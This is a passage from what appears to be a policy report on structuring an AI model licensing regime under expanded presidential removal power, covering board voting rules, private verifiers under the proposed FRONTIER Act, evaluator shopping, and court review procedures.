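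Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, worried about how much power it would give one person. A company that survives an investigation by one agency may not survive a new rule from another and a prosecution based on a third agency's regulations, now that one president directs all of them. He also noted that Congress can give a power away by a simple majority, but probably needs a two-thirds vote to take it back if the president vetoes the attempt. Legislators should therefore put the limits on an AI licensing power into the original law, because they may be unable to add them later.

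Developers may also find presidential control unpredictable. Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more between administrations (*Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). A new president's appointees might reject a safeguard that their predecessors had accepted.

### What a drafter can still use

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several tools that Congress apparently still has, including Senate confirmation, procedural rules and voting requirements. The table adds other common provisions. The legal assessments are tentative because courts have had only a few months to apply the decision.

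| Provision | What it can still do | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Spread appointments over several presidencies | Safe if the president can end a term early |
| Required qualifications | Keep out nominees with no relevant expertise | Probably safe unless so narrow that Congress in effect picks the person |
| Party balance | Give the other party access to documents and a chance to dissent | Not decided in *Slaughter*, and easy to evade through dismissals |
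| Quorum or supermajority vote | Stop the president's appointees from acting alone | Apparently safe, though a president might challenge it |
| Fees from developers | Reduce dependence on the annual budget | Safe if Congress authorises them |
| Senate confirmation | Let senators reject a nominee | Safe, because the Constitution provides for it |
| Job protection for technical staff | Make it harder to punish a tester for an unwelcome result | Uncertain |
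| A state agency | Put the decision outside the president's control | Unaffected by *Slaughter*, but Congress can override state law |

A supermajority rule may be the most useful of these. Suppose the body has five members, three from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to deny a model a license. The president's three members couldn't block a critic's model by themselves. Firing the other two wouldn't help, because the remaining three would still be one vote short. The president would have to find more cooperative replacements and have the Senate confirm them.

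The harm a four-vote rule could do depends on what happens when the members can't agree. If developers may release a model unless four members vote to refuse it, a deadlocked body will let dangerous models out. If approval also takes four votes, any two members can hold up every release in the country. Congress could require four votes to refuse and three to approve. The president's three members then couldn't block a critic's model on their own, but they could approve an ally's dangerous one. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

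Congress could ban the White House from directing individual cases, but that ban would be harder to preserve because the president could dismiss any commissioner who relied on it. A safer rule would probably require officials to put any White House instruction about an application in writing and add it to the public file. The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work, according to the Congressional Research Service.

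Job protection for the staff matters because they run the tests. Roberts did not say whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom an agency head appoints, or what happens to ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad" and could reach virtually all federal employees. Before the decision, the administration had already moved to strip job protection from tens of thousands of posts that it classed as policy-making.

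States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns only the president's powers. California could protect members of its own AI commission from dismissal, if the state constitution allows. But the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and a state commission could do nothing about another export-control letter from the Commerce Department.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

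The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, had nearly every feature that advocates want for an AI regulator. It has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party (Morgan Lewis, *With a New Chair and Full Commission*, 2026). It charges fees to the companies it regulates. Until June 2025, no president had fired a commissioner.

The White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by email shortly after 6 p.m. on Friday 13 June 2025. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that he had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce and didn't see the message until Monday. Hanson called the dismissal illegal. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a White House spokeswoman said that organisations work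 better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law, so legal protection against such dismissals had failed a year before the court abolished it.

The White House had already gained influence over the commission's rules. An executive order of February 2025 requires the NRC to send significant rules to the White House for review and possible edits (Michigan Public, 2025). The public sees a draft only after the two sides agree on it. If they can't agree, the president decides. White House review has not always made the agency faster. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there the following February.

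Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. A senior Energy Department lawyer sits on a committee that guides the agency's reforms. The NRC also lost more than a tenth of its staff in a year.

Annie Caputo's departure suggests that the dispute was about more than policy. Caputo, a Republican commissioner, wanted to relax standards she thought excessive, so she broadly agreed with the administration. According to three people, a White House official made clear to her at a meeting that the Energy Secretary was in charge. She resigned that summer, citing family reasons, but two people said she felt slighted or expected to be fired.

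Radiation limits show how influence can work without an order. For decades nuclear operators had to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The Energy Department dropped that principle in January 2026, and its secretary signed a memo saying that one purpose was to advance talks with the NRC about relaxing the NRC's own standards. In July the NRC proposed to remove the principle from its rules too. The commissioners may sincerely agree that the old standard was too strict, as the industry had long argued. But Congress had separated the promoter of nuclear power from its regulator so that nobody would have to wonder whether the promoter had influenced such a decision.

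The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejects this account. He told a House hearing that the agency was not under attack (E&E News, *‘Not under attack’*), and argued in June that independence need not mean isolation (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). The NRC (2026) credits the president's reforms with historic licensing firsts and says it has kept safety intact. Some of the new rules also preserve the agency's judgement on paper. One from October lets applicants use test data from military and Energy Department reactors, but they must still show that they meet the NRC's own requirements (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*).

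Camacho's evidence concerns rules, staff and influence at the top of the NRC. It includes no case of the NRC granting a licence to reward a company or refusing one to punish it. An AI agency would face more temptation to do this because AI systems, unlike reactors, answer questions about the president.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Maggetti (2007) examined whether legal independence makes agencies independent in practice, comparing 16 regulators in Western Europe. The study used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how far each case fits a category and then looks for conditions that always accompany a result. It found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient to explain independence in practice. Some agencies with weak legal protection were left alone, while some with strong protection were not.

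Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used the appointment of agencies' chief executives in Western Europe as a proxy for actual independence. They found that legal independence mattered, as did the rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a change. This is compatible with legal independence being neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence, since it can still make actual independence more likely. The proxy is crude, though, because a government can appoint a neutral expert and still pressure her in private.

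In *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, Hanretty examined competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that legal independence had a positive and statistically significant effect on the quality of their work. More staff and wider powers also improved quality. Formal accountability to politicians did not improve it, and Hanretty found no sign that such accountability made independence work better by discouraging laziness.

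This counts somewhat against Roberts's argument, but formal accountability in these countries differs from an American president's power to dismiss officials. Competition authorities also deal with mergers and cartels, where mistakes are rarely fatal. The studies support giving an AI agency whatever legal independence remains available, and suggest a well-staffed agency in a country with strong courts will benefit more from it.

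### Signs that independence is failing

Empty seats are the easiest sign to see. By the time of *Slaughter*, the FTC had only two of its five commissioners, both Republicans. Vacancies can also result from slow Senate confirmations, so it matters whether the president has nominated anyone and whether the missing members all come from one party.

Direct orders are harder to detect, because the people who receive them usually want to keep their jobs and so have a reason not to report them. Internal disagreement can be a clue. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC asked for the commissioners' voting records and for the staff's formal objections to the agency's rewrite of 47 regulations. If so large a rewrite drew almost no written objections, the staff might all agree with it, or they might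 be afraid to object.

An agency may also start asking for less outside advice. In November the NRC limited its independent safety committee's reviews to significant issues, such as "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This may be sensible, since the committee's chairman supported the change and experts' time is limited. It would look worse if the agency decided case by case which designs were novel enough to need a review.

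For an AI body, unexplained reversals would probably be the most telling sign of political interference. Suppose its testers recommend approving a model on Monday and the commissioners refuse it on Thursday. New test results would explain the change. But if the only thing that happened in between was that the developer's chief executive criticised the president, the commissioners should have to justify the refusal.

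### Independence from the companies

All of these protections guard against politicians and do little to stop regulatory capture, such as the Civil Aeronautics Board's protection of established airlines. Commissioners with secure jobs would still rely on developers for information and recruits, and might hope to work for them later. Funding the agency through fees could make this worse, because a handful of frontier companies would provide most of its income and could complain about poor service.

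Gorsuch describes William Humphrey, for example, as a former congressman who owed his FTC post mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps also to close ties with lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. The ruling that was the legal basis for independent agencies for 90 years would have protected him in that job. Limits on commissioners' shareholdings and on moving between the agency and the industry would have addressed any ties to lumber companies more directly.

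## Adding outside boards and private verifiers

Besides choosing who runs the agency, Congress can stop any one official from deciding alone. It could give part of the decision to a multistakeholder board, or license several private organisations to judge developers' safety under officials' supervision.

### Appointing a board and counting its votes

A board can govern the licensing body and vote on whether a developer may release a model, or it can advise the officials who decide. The choice affects who may appoint the members. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't itself appoint people who enforce federal law. By the same reasoning, a trade association or a university probably couldn't fill a seat on a board with power to refuse models. The president or a department head would have to appoint the members, and the president could probably dismiss them.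 Outside groups could choose the members of an advisory board more freely.

Reserving seats for particular groups limits the president less than it seems. "Civil society" includes campaigners who want to stop frontier development and others who oppose any licence, so a president could fill those seats with allies and still obey the law. Congress could require the president to choose from a shortlist that outside bodies draw up, though a president might challenge a very short list.

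Suppose a governing board has nine members: three from industry and two each from academia, civil society and government. If refusing a model takes five votes, the industry members need two allies to prevent the refusal of a dangerous model or to block a competitor's safe one. If refusal takes six votes, they need only one ally to prevent the refusal of the dangerous model but three to block the competitor's. A higher threshold therefore protects applicants from their rivals but makes it easier for industry members to shield dangerous models from refusal.

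Conflict-of-interest rules usually make a member step aside when her own employer applies for a license. That isn't enough here, because a member from a rival company gains if the board refuses the application. With so few companies developing frontier AI, almost every industry member would have a stake in almost every decision. It would be safer to let industry members explain the technology but not vote.

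Nonbinding advice may not change a decision. In November 2020, an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. On one central question about the evidence, ten members voted against the drug, none voted for it and one was uncertain. The agency approved it the following June, and three committee members resigned. The vote didn't stop the approval, but it let the public see that the agency had overruled its experts. An AI board could make such disagreements visible too if it voted in public before officials decided.

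### Boards that practitioners control

American states have long let professions regulate themselves through occupational licensing boards, which decide who may work as a dentist or a barber. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, counted 1,790 such boards and found that state law required 85% of them to have a majority of members working in the profession. These members understand the work, but they also earn more when fewer people are licensed to do it.

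Dentists elected six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board, hygienists elected one, and the governor appointed one to represent consumers. In the 2000s, people who weren't dentists began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and from 2006 it sent at least 47 letters ordering the newcomers and their suppliers to stop. State law didn't specify that whitening teeth was dentistry. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in that period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

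The Federal Trade Commission treated the letters as an illegal restraint on competition. The board replied that, as a state agency, it was exempt from antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by active members of the market it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it.

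The ruling applies to state boards, so it wouldn't directly govern a federal one. But an AI board on which the largest developers held most of the votes would have the same reason to find a start-up's safeguards inadequate. It could also justify that finding more easily, since few outsiders could tell whether the technical objection was sincere.

The evidence that adding more public members would help is weak. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2010) compared state medical boards between 1993 and 2003. Boards with more staff, and boards that were organisationally independent of the state government, disciplined doctors more often. Public oversight made no apparent difference. The study looked at discipline rather than the treatment of competitors, so it doesn't show whether public members would have stopped the dentists' letters. It suggests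 that an AI board would need its own technical staff, because a lay member who relies on industry colleagues for explanations is poorly placed to disagree with them.

### A lay majority at Britain's fertility regulator

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, goes much further than adding a consumer representative. By law, its chair, its deputy chair and at least half of all its members must be neither doctors nor scientists involved in embryo research or fertility treatment. Clinics therefore can't control the authority by winning over only its professional members.

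The authority still uses experts. Before it allowed mitochondrial donation, a technique that uses a second woman's egg to avoid passing on certain inherited diseases, it had a scientific panel review the safety evidence several times. In 2016 the panel recommended cautious use. The authority, whose members are mostly lay people, then had to decide whether the risk was acceptable, and it agreed to consider applications case by case.

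An AI body could divide the work in the same way. A lay majority would add little to the technical question of whether testers can get round a model's safeguards. But deciding whether a 1% chance that they can is too high partly means deciding how much risk the public should bear, and an AI company's engineers have no special claim to make that decision.

The British authority is one regulator with no obvious comparison group, so nobody can say how much of its record is due to its lay majority. In 2010 ministers announced a plan to abolish it, but they later kept it, which suggests it had earned some trust. Even with a lay majority, the authority overreached in 2007, when it searched two London clinics under warrants that the High Court later found unlawful.

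### Competing private regulators

An outside board brings more people into a single decision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes several private regulators that developers could choose among. A government commission would license regulators that had the necessary expertise and were independent of the industry. Each regulator would publish its own safety standards, certify developers that met them and audit each developer once a year.

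Developers wouldn't have to be certified. A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over harm users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. An uncertified developer could still release its models, but would face the ordinary risk of being sued. Because the scheme wouldn't require a licence to release a model, a hostile official couldn't use it to keep a critic's model off the market.

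Ball expects competition to keep the private regulators from becoming slow and expensive, as a single agency might. One could specialise in open models, and another could use AI systems to monitor companies continuously. He took much of the idea from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Developers might choose whichever private regulator is least demanding. To discourage this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a private regulator's licence if it finds that the regulator ignored violations. Every developer that regulator certified would then lose its legal protection, so a careful company would have a reason to avoid a regulator known for being lenient with careless ones.

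The threat to revoke a private regulator's licence may be too drastic to carry out. If one regulator had certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits over one company's failure. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt instrument and wants the commission to keep it for serious misconduct. If the commission hesitated even then, the lenient regulator would stay in business.

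Ball tries to protect the commission from politics by keeping its job narrow. It would have no broad power to write rules and could judge applicants only on their technical ability to certify. Heads of agencies with AI expertise would hold some seats, and Congress and the president would appoint the other members. *Buckley* casts doubt on whether Congress could appoint members of a federal commission, though a state could design its commission differently.

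California considered a similar scheme in SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. In its first version, the attorney general would have licensed private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Developers they certified would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version gave the licensing power to a new state commission. The legislature instead passed SB 53, a disclosure law, that year.

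### Who licenses verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the biggest AI developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). This would apply to developers that, over the past three years, had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller frontier developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety plans, and the auditor wouldn't need a licence. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a company with enormous spending and no revenue would escape the stricter requirement, because a company must meet both financial thresholds.

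A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, and the bill doesn't require the Senate to confirm the choice. The Under Secretary would have to write detailed licensing rules, after taking public comment, within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its procedure for getting developers to fix problems, its approach to keeping up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan was adequate. An element is adequate if it can ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

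Under that definition, a private company would make the kind of judgement that Britain gives to a mostly lay authority. Two honest verifiers could agree on the chance that a model will help someone make a virus and still disagree about whether its benefits to medicine justify that chance. But the bill limits the risks they may consider. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Political persuasion isn't on the list, so a verifier would have little excuse to judge a model's opinions.

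The Under Secretary would have to withdraw a licence after finding any of the following:

- the verifier's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the verifier departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work;
- a change had compromised its independence from the industry;
- models it had verified fell short of acceptable mitigation, unless it had caught the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make;
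- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

The exception for a verifier that caught the problem is sensible because it rewards verifiers for reporting problems. The ground about obsolete methods is more open to abuse, because AI changes so quickly that an official could probably call any verifier's methods obsolete in a given year.

The bill also includes a small version of an advisory board, in which expert panels on particular risks would advise the Under Secretary on granting and withdrawing licences. The bill doesn't specify who would sit on the panels, or require the Under Secretary to follow their advice or explain a decision to ignore it.

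### What a verifier's finding triggers

In the earlier example, a developer plans to release a model on 1 March with weak safeguards against its use to make a virus. If its verifier reports the weakness on 10 January, the report goes to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't hide it. By 24 January the developer must explain what it will do. The verifier must state within a week of that reply whether it is adequate. By 9 February the developer must send the Under Secretary a further report that includes the verifier's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original findings.

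The developer can still release the model on 1 March even if it does nothing about the weakness. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the reports, but none for rejecting the verifier's recommendations. Commerce's rules might require developers to fix problems in some cases.

If the verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model by emergency order. The Secretary can also act without a referral. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement. A private verifier therefore can't stop a release on its own, and its approval doesn't prevent the Secretary from intervening.

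The FRONTIER Act would also partly end improvised licensing. Its emergency orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction based substantially on that ground. But Lutnick justified the June order by citing the danger that foreign military intelligence would get Anthropic's models. A future Secretary could argue that this danger is a different ground and use export controls again.

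Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to two House committees. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, was pressing for a September committee session on the bill and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The revised FRONTIER Act was still before Congress in December.

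### Evaluator shopping and the trial in Gujarat

Under the bill, very large developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. King counts this as a strength, because no developer wants a verifier that charges too much or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer that just wants quick, cheap approval would have the same preferences. These preferences don't reward a verifier for finding problems, so only the threat of losing its licence would push it to be strict.

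Evaluator shopping means looking for the verifier most likely to approve a model, and it can work even if every verifier is honest. Suppose three verifiers use different methods, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing a model with weak safeguards. A developer assigned one at random has a 30% chance of approval, but that rises to 66% if the developer can try all three and use the best result. Sending every report straight to the government makes this harder, but a developer can still ask verifiers about their methods before hiring one.

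Environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same arrangement. Industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with an alternative, covering 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

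Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

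These are large effects, and random assignment and pooled fees are easy to copy. But the experiment introduced all its changes together, so it can't show how well random assignment or pooled fees would work if measurements weren't repeated. Measurements are also harder to repeat on an AI model than on a chimney. Two competent, honest teams can reach different conclusions about a model's safeguards, so a regulator would find it harder to prove that a verifier had been lenient.

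The FRONTIER Act relies on conflict-of-interest rules, disclosure of verifiers' funding, and a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers are really independent. It does not require random assignment or pooled fees. It also makes a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. For carelessness alone, the main penalty a verifier would face is losing its licence.

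ARI trusts verifiers much less, and would bring them in over three phases. At first, government examiners would do all the work, because no healthy market of verifiers exists yet. Once officials certified that enough qualified verifiers existed for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government examiners. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier for each risk and the government would assign another. A large difference between their assessments would prompt a review, so a developer would gain little by choosing a lenient verifier if the assigned one was strict.

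Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's income that can come from any one developer, rotate verifiers periodically and restrict staff moves between verifiers and developers. Verifiers would lose their protection from lawsuits once the system depended mainly on their work. They would only ever check whether a developer had followed its safety plan, while the government decided whether the plan was good enough.

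| | Who licenses verifiers | Who chooses the verifier | Is it compulsory? | Result of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Government commission | Developer | No | Possible loss of protection from lawsuits |
| SB 813 | Attorney general, later a state commission | Developer | No | Possible loss of the certificate and the legal defence |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Developer | For very large developers | Reports to the government and a possible emergency order |
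| ARI, final phase | Government regulator | Developer chooses one, government assigns another | For all covered developers | Government decides on penalties |

In ARI's final phase, the government assigns the second verifier, but ARI doesn't require the choice to be random. An official could assign the strictest verifier to a critic and the most lenient to a friend. Random assignment would prevent both this and evaluator shopping, because neither the official nor the developer could choose the verifier. With only three or four verifiers, however, a developer would often get one it already knew.

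### The aviation regulator's delegation to Boeing

ARI looks wise to insist that government examiners keep doing some of the work, given what happened in aviation. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. Since 2009, Boeing has run a unit whose members it pays to check designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA relies on the arrangement because it has too few engineers to examine everything itself.

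In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found that Boeing hadn't shared with the FAA the result of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

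Besides faulting delegation, the committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts to Boeing's benefit. Later in 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work and banned companies from interfering with them. The FAA also took back the final inspection of some new aircraft, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of that work.

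AI verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's unit, because they wouldn't be the developer's employees. They would still depend on developers for income unless Congress pooled the fees. Commerce could also come to rely on verifiers as the FAA relied on Boeing. If they did all the testing for ten years, Commerce might no longer employ anyone able to tell whether a verifier's report was wrong. ARI would have government examiners do a share of the work on every risk in every phase, partly so that they can reproduce a verifier's results.

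### Where the gatekeeping power goes

Having several verifiers makes it harder to punish a critic through testing. When a single agency runs the tests, a hostile official can tell the testers to keep looking until they find a fault. A developer with five verifiers to choose from can leave one that treats it unfairly, and a verifier that serves several companies would damage its business by inventing faults. The official would also have to judge verifiers on their general methods, usually before anyone knew which models they would assess.

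But whoever licenses the verifiers gains a less visible kind of power. An Under Secretary who wanted to punish a developer for criticism could withdraw its verifier's licence on the ground that the verifier's methods were obsolete. The developer would then have to find another verifier or face fines of up to $1 million a day, and the FRONTIER Act sets no grace period. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments at any time, for instance to check whether the developer had made recommended fixes. Verifiers would also have a reason to favour findings that pleased the government, because they would want to keep their licences.

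How much power shifts depends mainly on the number of verifiers. Withdrawing one verifier's licence would be an inconvenience for a developer if there were ten, but if there were only two, it could leave the developer with no verifier that had time to take it on. Under the bill's thresholds, only a handful of companies would have to hire one, so the market may never support many verifiers. Pooling fees would make verifiers less dependent on developers but would give officials control of verifiers' income, so Congress would need to set the payments in advance.

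Congress could reduce the remaining power by giving verifiers' licences a fixed term, allowing early withdrawal only for proven misconduct, and giving developers several months to replace a verifier that loses its licence. It would also have to deal with an administration that didn't want verification at all. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to hire a verifier until at least a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take a client, so an Under Secretary could postpone the requirement indefinitely by licensing nobody.

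## Deadlines, burden of proof and review by courts

If a licensing body denies a model a license for a forbidden reason, the developer's main remedy is to ask a judge to overturn the decision. The judge might be able to help within days, or only after the model is out of date. That depends on how Congress writes the rules on who must go to court, who must prove what, whether the developer can sell the model in the meantime, and how much the judge must defer to the agency.

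### Who has to go to court

Under most licensing laws, an applicant who is refused a licence has to sue to challenge the decision. Suppose the body refuses to license a model on 1 March, the day it was due for release, and the developer sues that day. The model stays off the market while the case runs. Anthropic's California lawsuit against the Pentagon took 171 days to reach the trial judge's final ruling. At that pace, the developer would win on 19 August, when its rivals might have released something better. An official could therefore do the developer most of the harm of a lasting refusal, even if he expected the court to overturn his decision.

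Anthropic offers legislators the option of the opposite arrangement, in which the agency would have to sue and ask a judge to fine a developer or ban a model. In the example, the developer could sell its model from 1 March unless the agency persuaded a judge to stop it first. A slow court would be dangerous if the model really could help someone make a virus, so for imminent catastrophic risks Anthropic would allow either a fast-tracked lawsuit or a provisional ban that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it.

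In an emergency, ARI would let a senior official issue an order that takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the government petitions a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the judge considered the petition, but would lapse if the judge did not rule within a fixed period. ARI does not specify how long that period is, although it matters more than the 72 hours because petitioning is easy.

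American merger law already works much like Anthropic's option. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, but the government must go to court to block the deal. Companies often abandon a merger once the government sues, because they can't keep the deal together through months of litigation. Having to sue therefore limits an agency's power, but companies still have reason to take its threats seriously.

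A law that sets a deadline for deciding a developer's application must also specify what happens if the agency misses it. Under OpenAI's plan for testing, the developer could go ahead. Congress could instead treat silence as a refusal, which the developer could then challenge. The Food and Drug Administration has 180 days by statute to act on a new drug application, but missing the deadline doesn't approve the drug.

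Deadlines can also make officials careless. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The US Food and Drug Administration disputed their data. But an AI tester who had no result a day before the deadline would face the same temptation to approve.

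### What each side has to prove

Suppose government testers bypass a model's safeguards in an afternoon and obtain instructions for making a virus, but the developer's experts say the instructions wouldn't produce a working one. The judge can't tell whether the experts are right. The model then stays off the market if the developer has the burden of proof, and goes on sale if the agency has it.

The amount of proof matters too. In an ordinary civil lawsuit, the side with the burden must show that its claim is more likely true than not. ARI would require the government to produce "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, that phrase means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if the judge would have reached a different one. ARI would get the government into court quickly, but one competent test report might be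 enough to meet this standard.

A higher standard of proof could be dangerous if it applied to the wrong question. A 5% chance that a model will help cause an epidemic is a good reason to block it, but no agency could prove that the epidemic would probably happen. It would be better to require the agency to prove that the model's safeguards are weak. For example, it might have to show that testers using the published method got past the safeguards more often than the published limit allows, which a judge with no scientific training could check.

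The agency may also want to keep some of its evidence secret, which courts have allowed up to a point. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese citizens, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the company had a constitutional right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The ruling came nearly two years after the order, and Ralls later settled.

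There is usually less reason to keep evidence secret from a developer when it concerns the developer's own model. The developer needs to see a jailbreak to fix it, and a court can keep the prompts out of the public file. There is more reason to withhold intelligence about which foreign group plans to use the jailbreak. A law could let the judge read that intelligence privately, but require the government to give the developer a summary and forbid it to refuse a license on secret evidence alone.

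### Film licensing in Maryland

The Supreme Court considered most of these questions in a case about film licensing. For decades, Maryland had required anyone showing a film to first get a licence from the state's board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the board. The state admitted that the board would have licensed the film, but prosecuted and convicted him anyway.

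Maryland's law was a prior restraint, a rule that forbids publication until an official has given permission. American courts distrust such rules more than punishments after publication, because the public may never see what the official suppressed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Justice Brennan objected that the exhibitor had to start the lawsuit, that the film could not be shown in the meantime, and that nothing guaranteed a quick ruling. In the only reported case that indicated timing, the first ruling took four months.

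The court did not forbid film licensing, but it set three procedural requirements:

1. The censor has the burden of proving that the Constitution doesn't protect the film.
2. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or go to court. Any restraint before the judge rules may only preserve the existing situation, and must be brief.
3. The procedure must ensure a prompt final decision by a court.

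Brennan reasoned that a censor is likely to care less than a judge about free expression because "the censor's business is to censor". An AI safety official who fears blame for a dangerous approval may have a similar bias.

Maryland rewrote its law to comply, and its board lasted until 1981, long after every other state's board had closed. The new procedure put the work and expense of a lawsuit on the censors, but it didn't stop a state that wanted to keep licensing films. People who think AI licensing is necessary may find that reassuring, but Londoño and other critics could reply that good procedure helped a bad institution survive for another 16 years.

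AI developers may have no constitutional right to the *Freedman* procedure. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city didn't have to follow it when issuing permits for large events in parks, because the permit rules had nothing to do with what anyone said there. A licence that depends only on whether a model can help make a virus looks more like a park permit than a film licence. The less the grounds for refusal involve speech, the weaker the developer's claim to *Freedman*'s protections, so Congress would have to write those protections into the statute to guarantee them.

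### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption software, which could hide messages from its intelligence agencies. Publishing a program online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. He sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on academic speech.

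A trial judge agreed in 1996, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein. By then the Commerce Department ran the licensing scheme under the same set of regulations that Lutnick would use against Anthropic. The panel found that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that an application could wait indefinitely once referred to the president, and that the applicant couldn't get ordinary court review. The scheme therefore lacked the protections *Freedman* requires.

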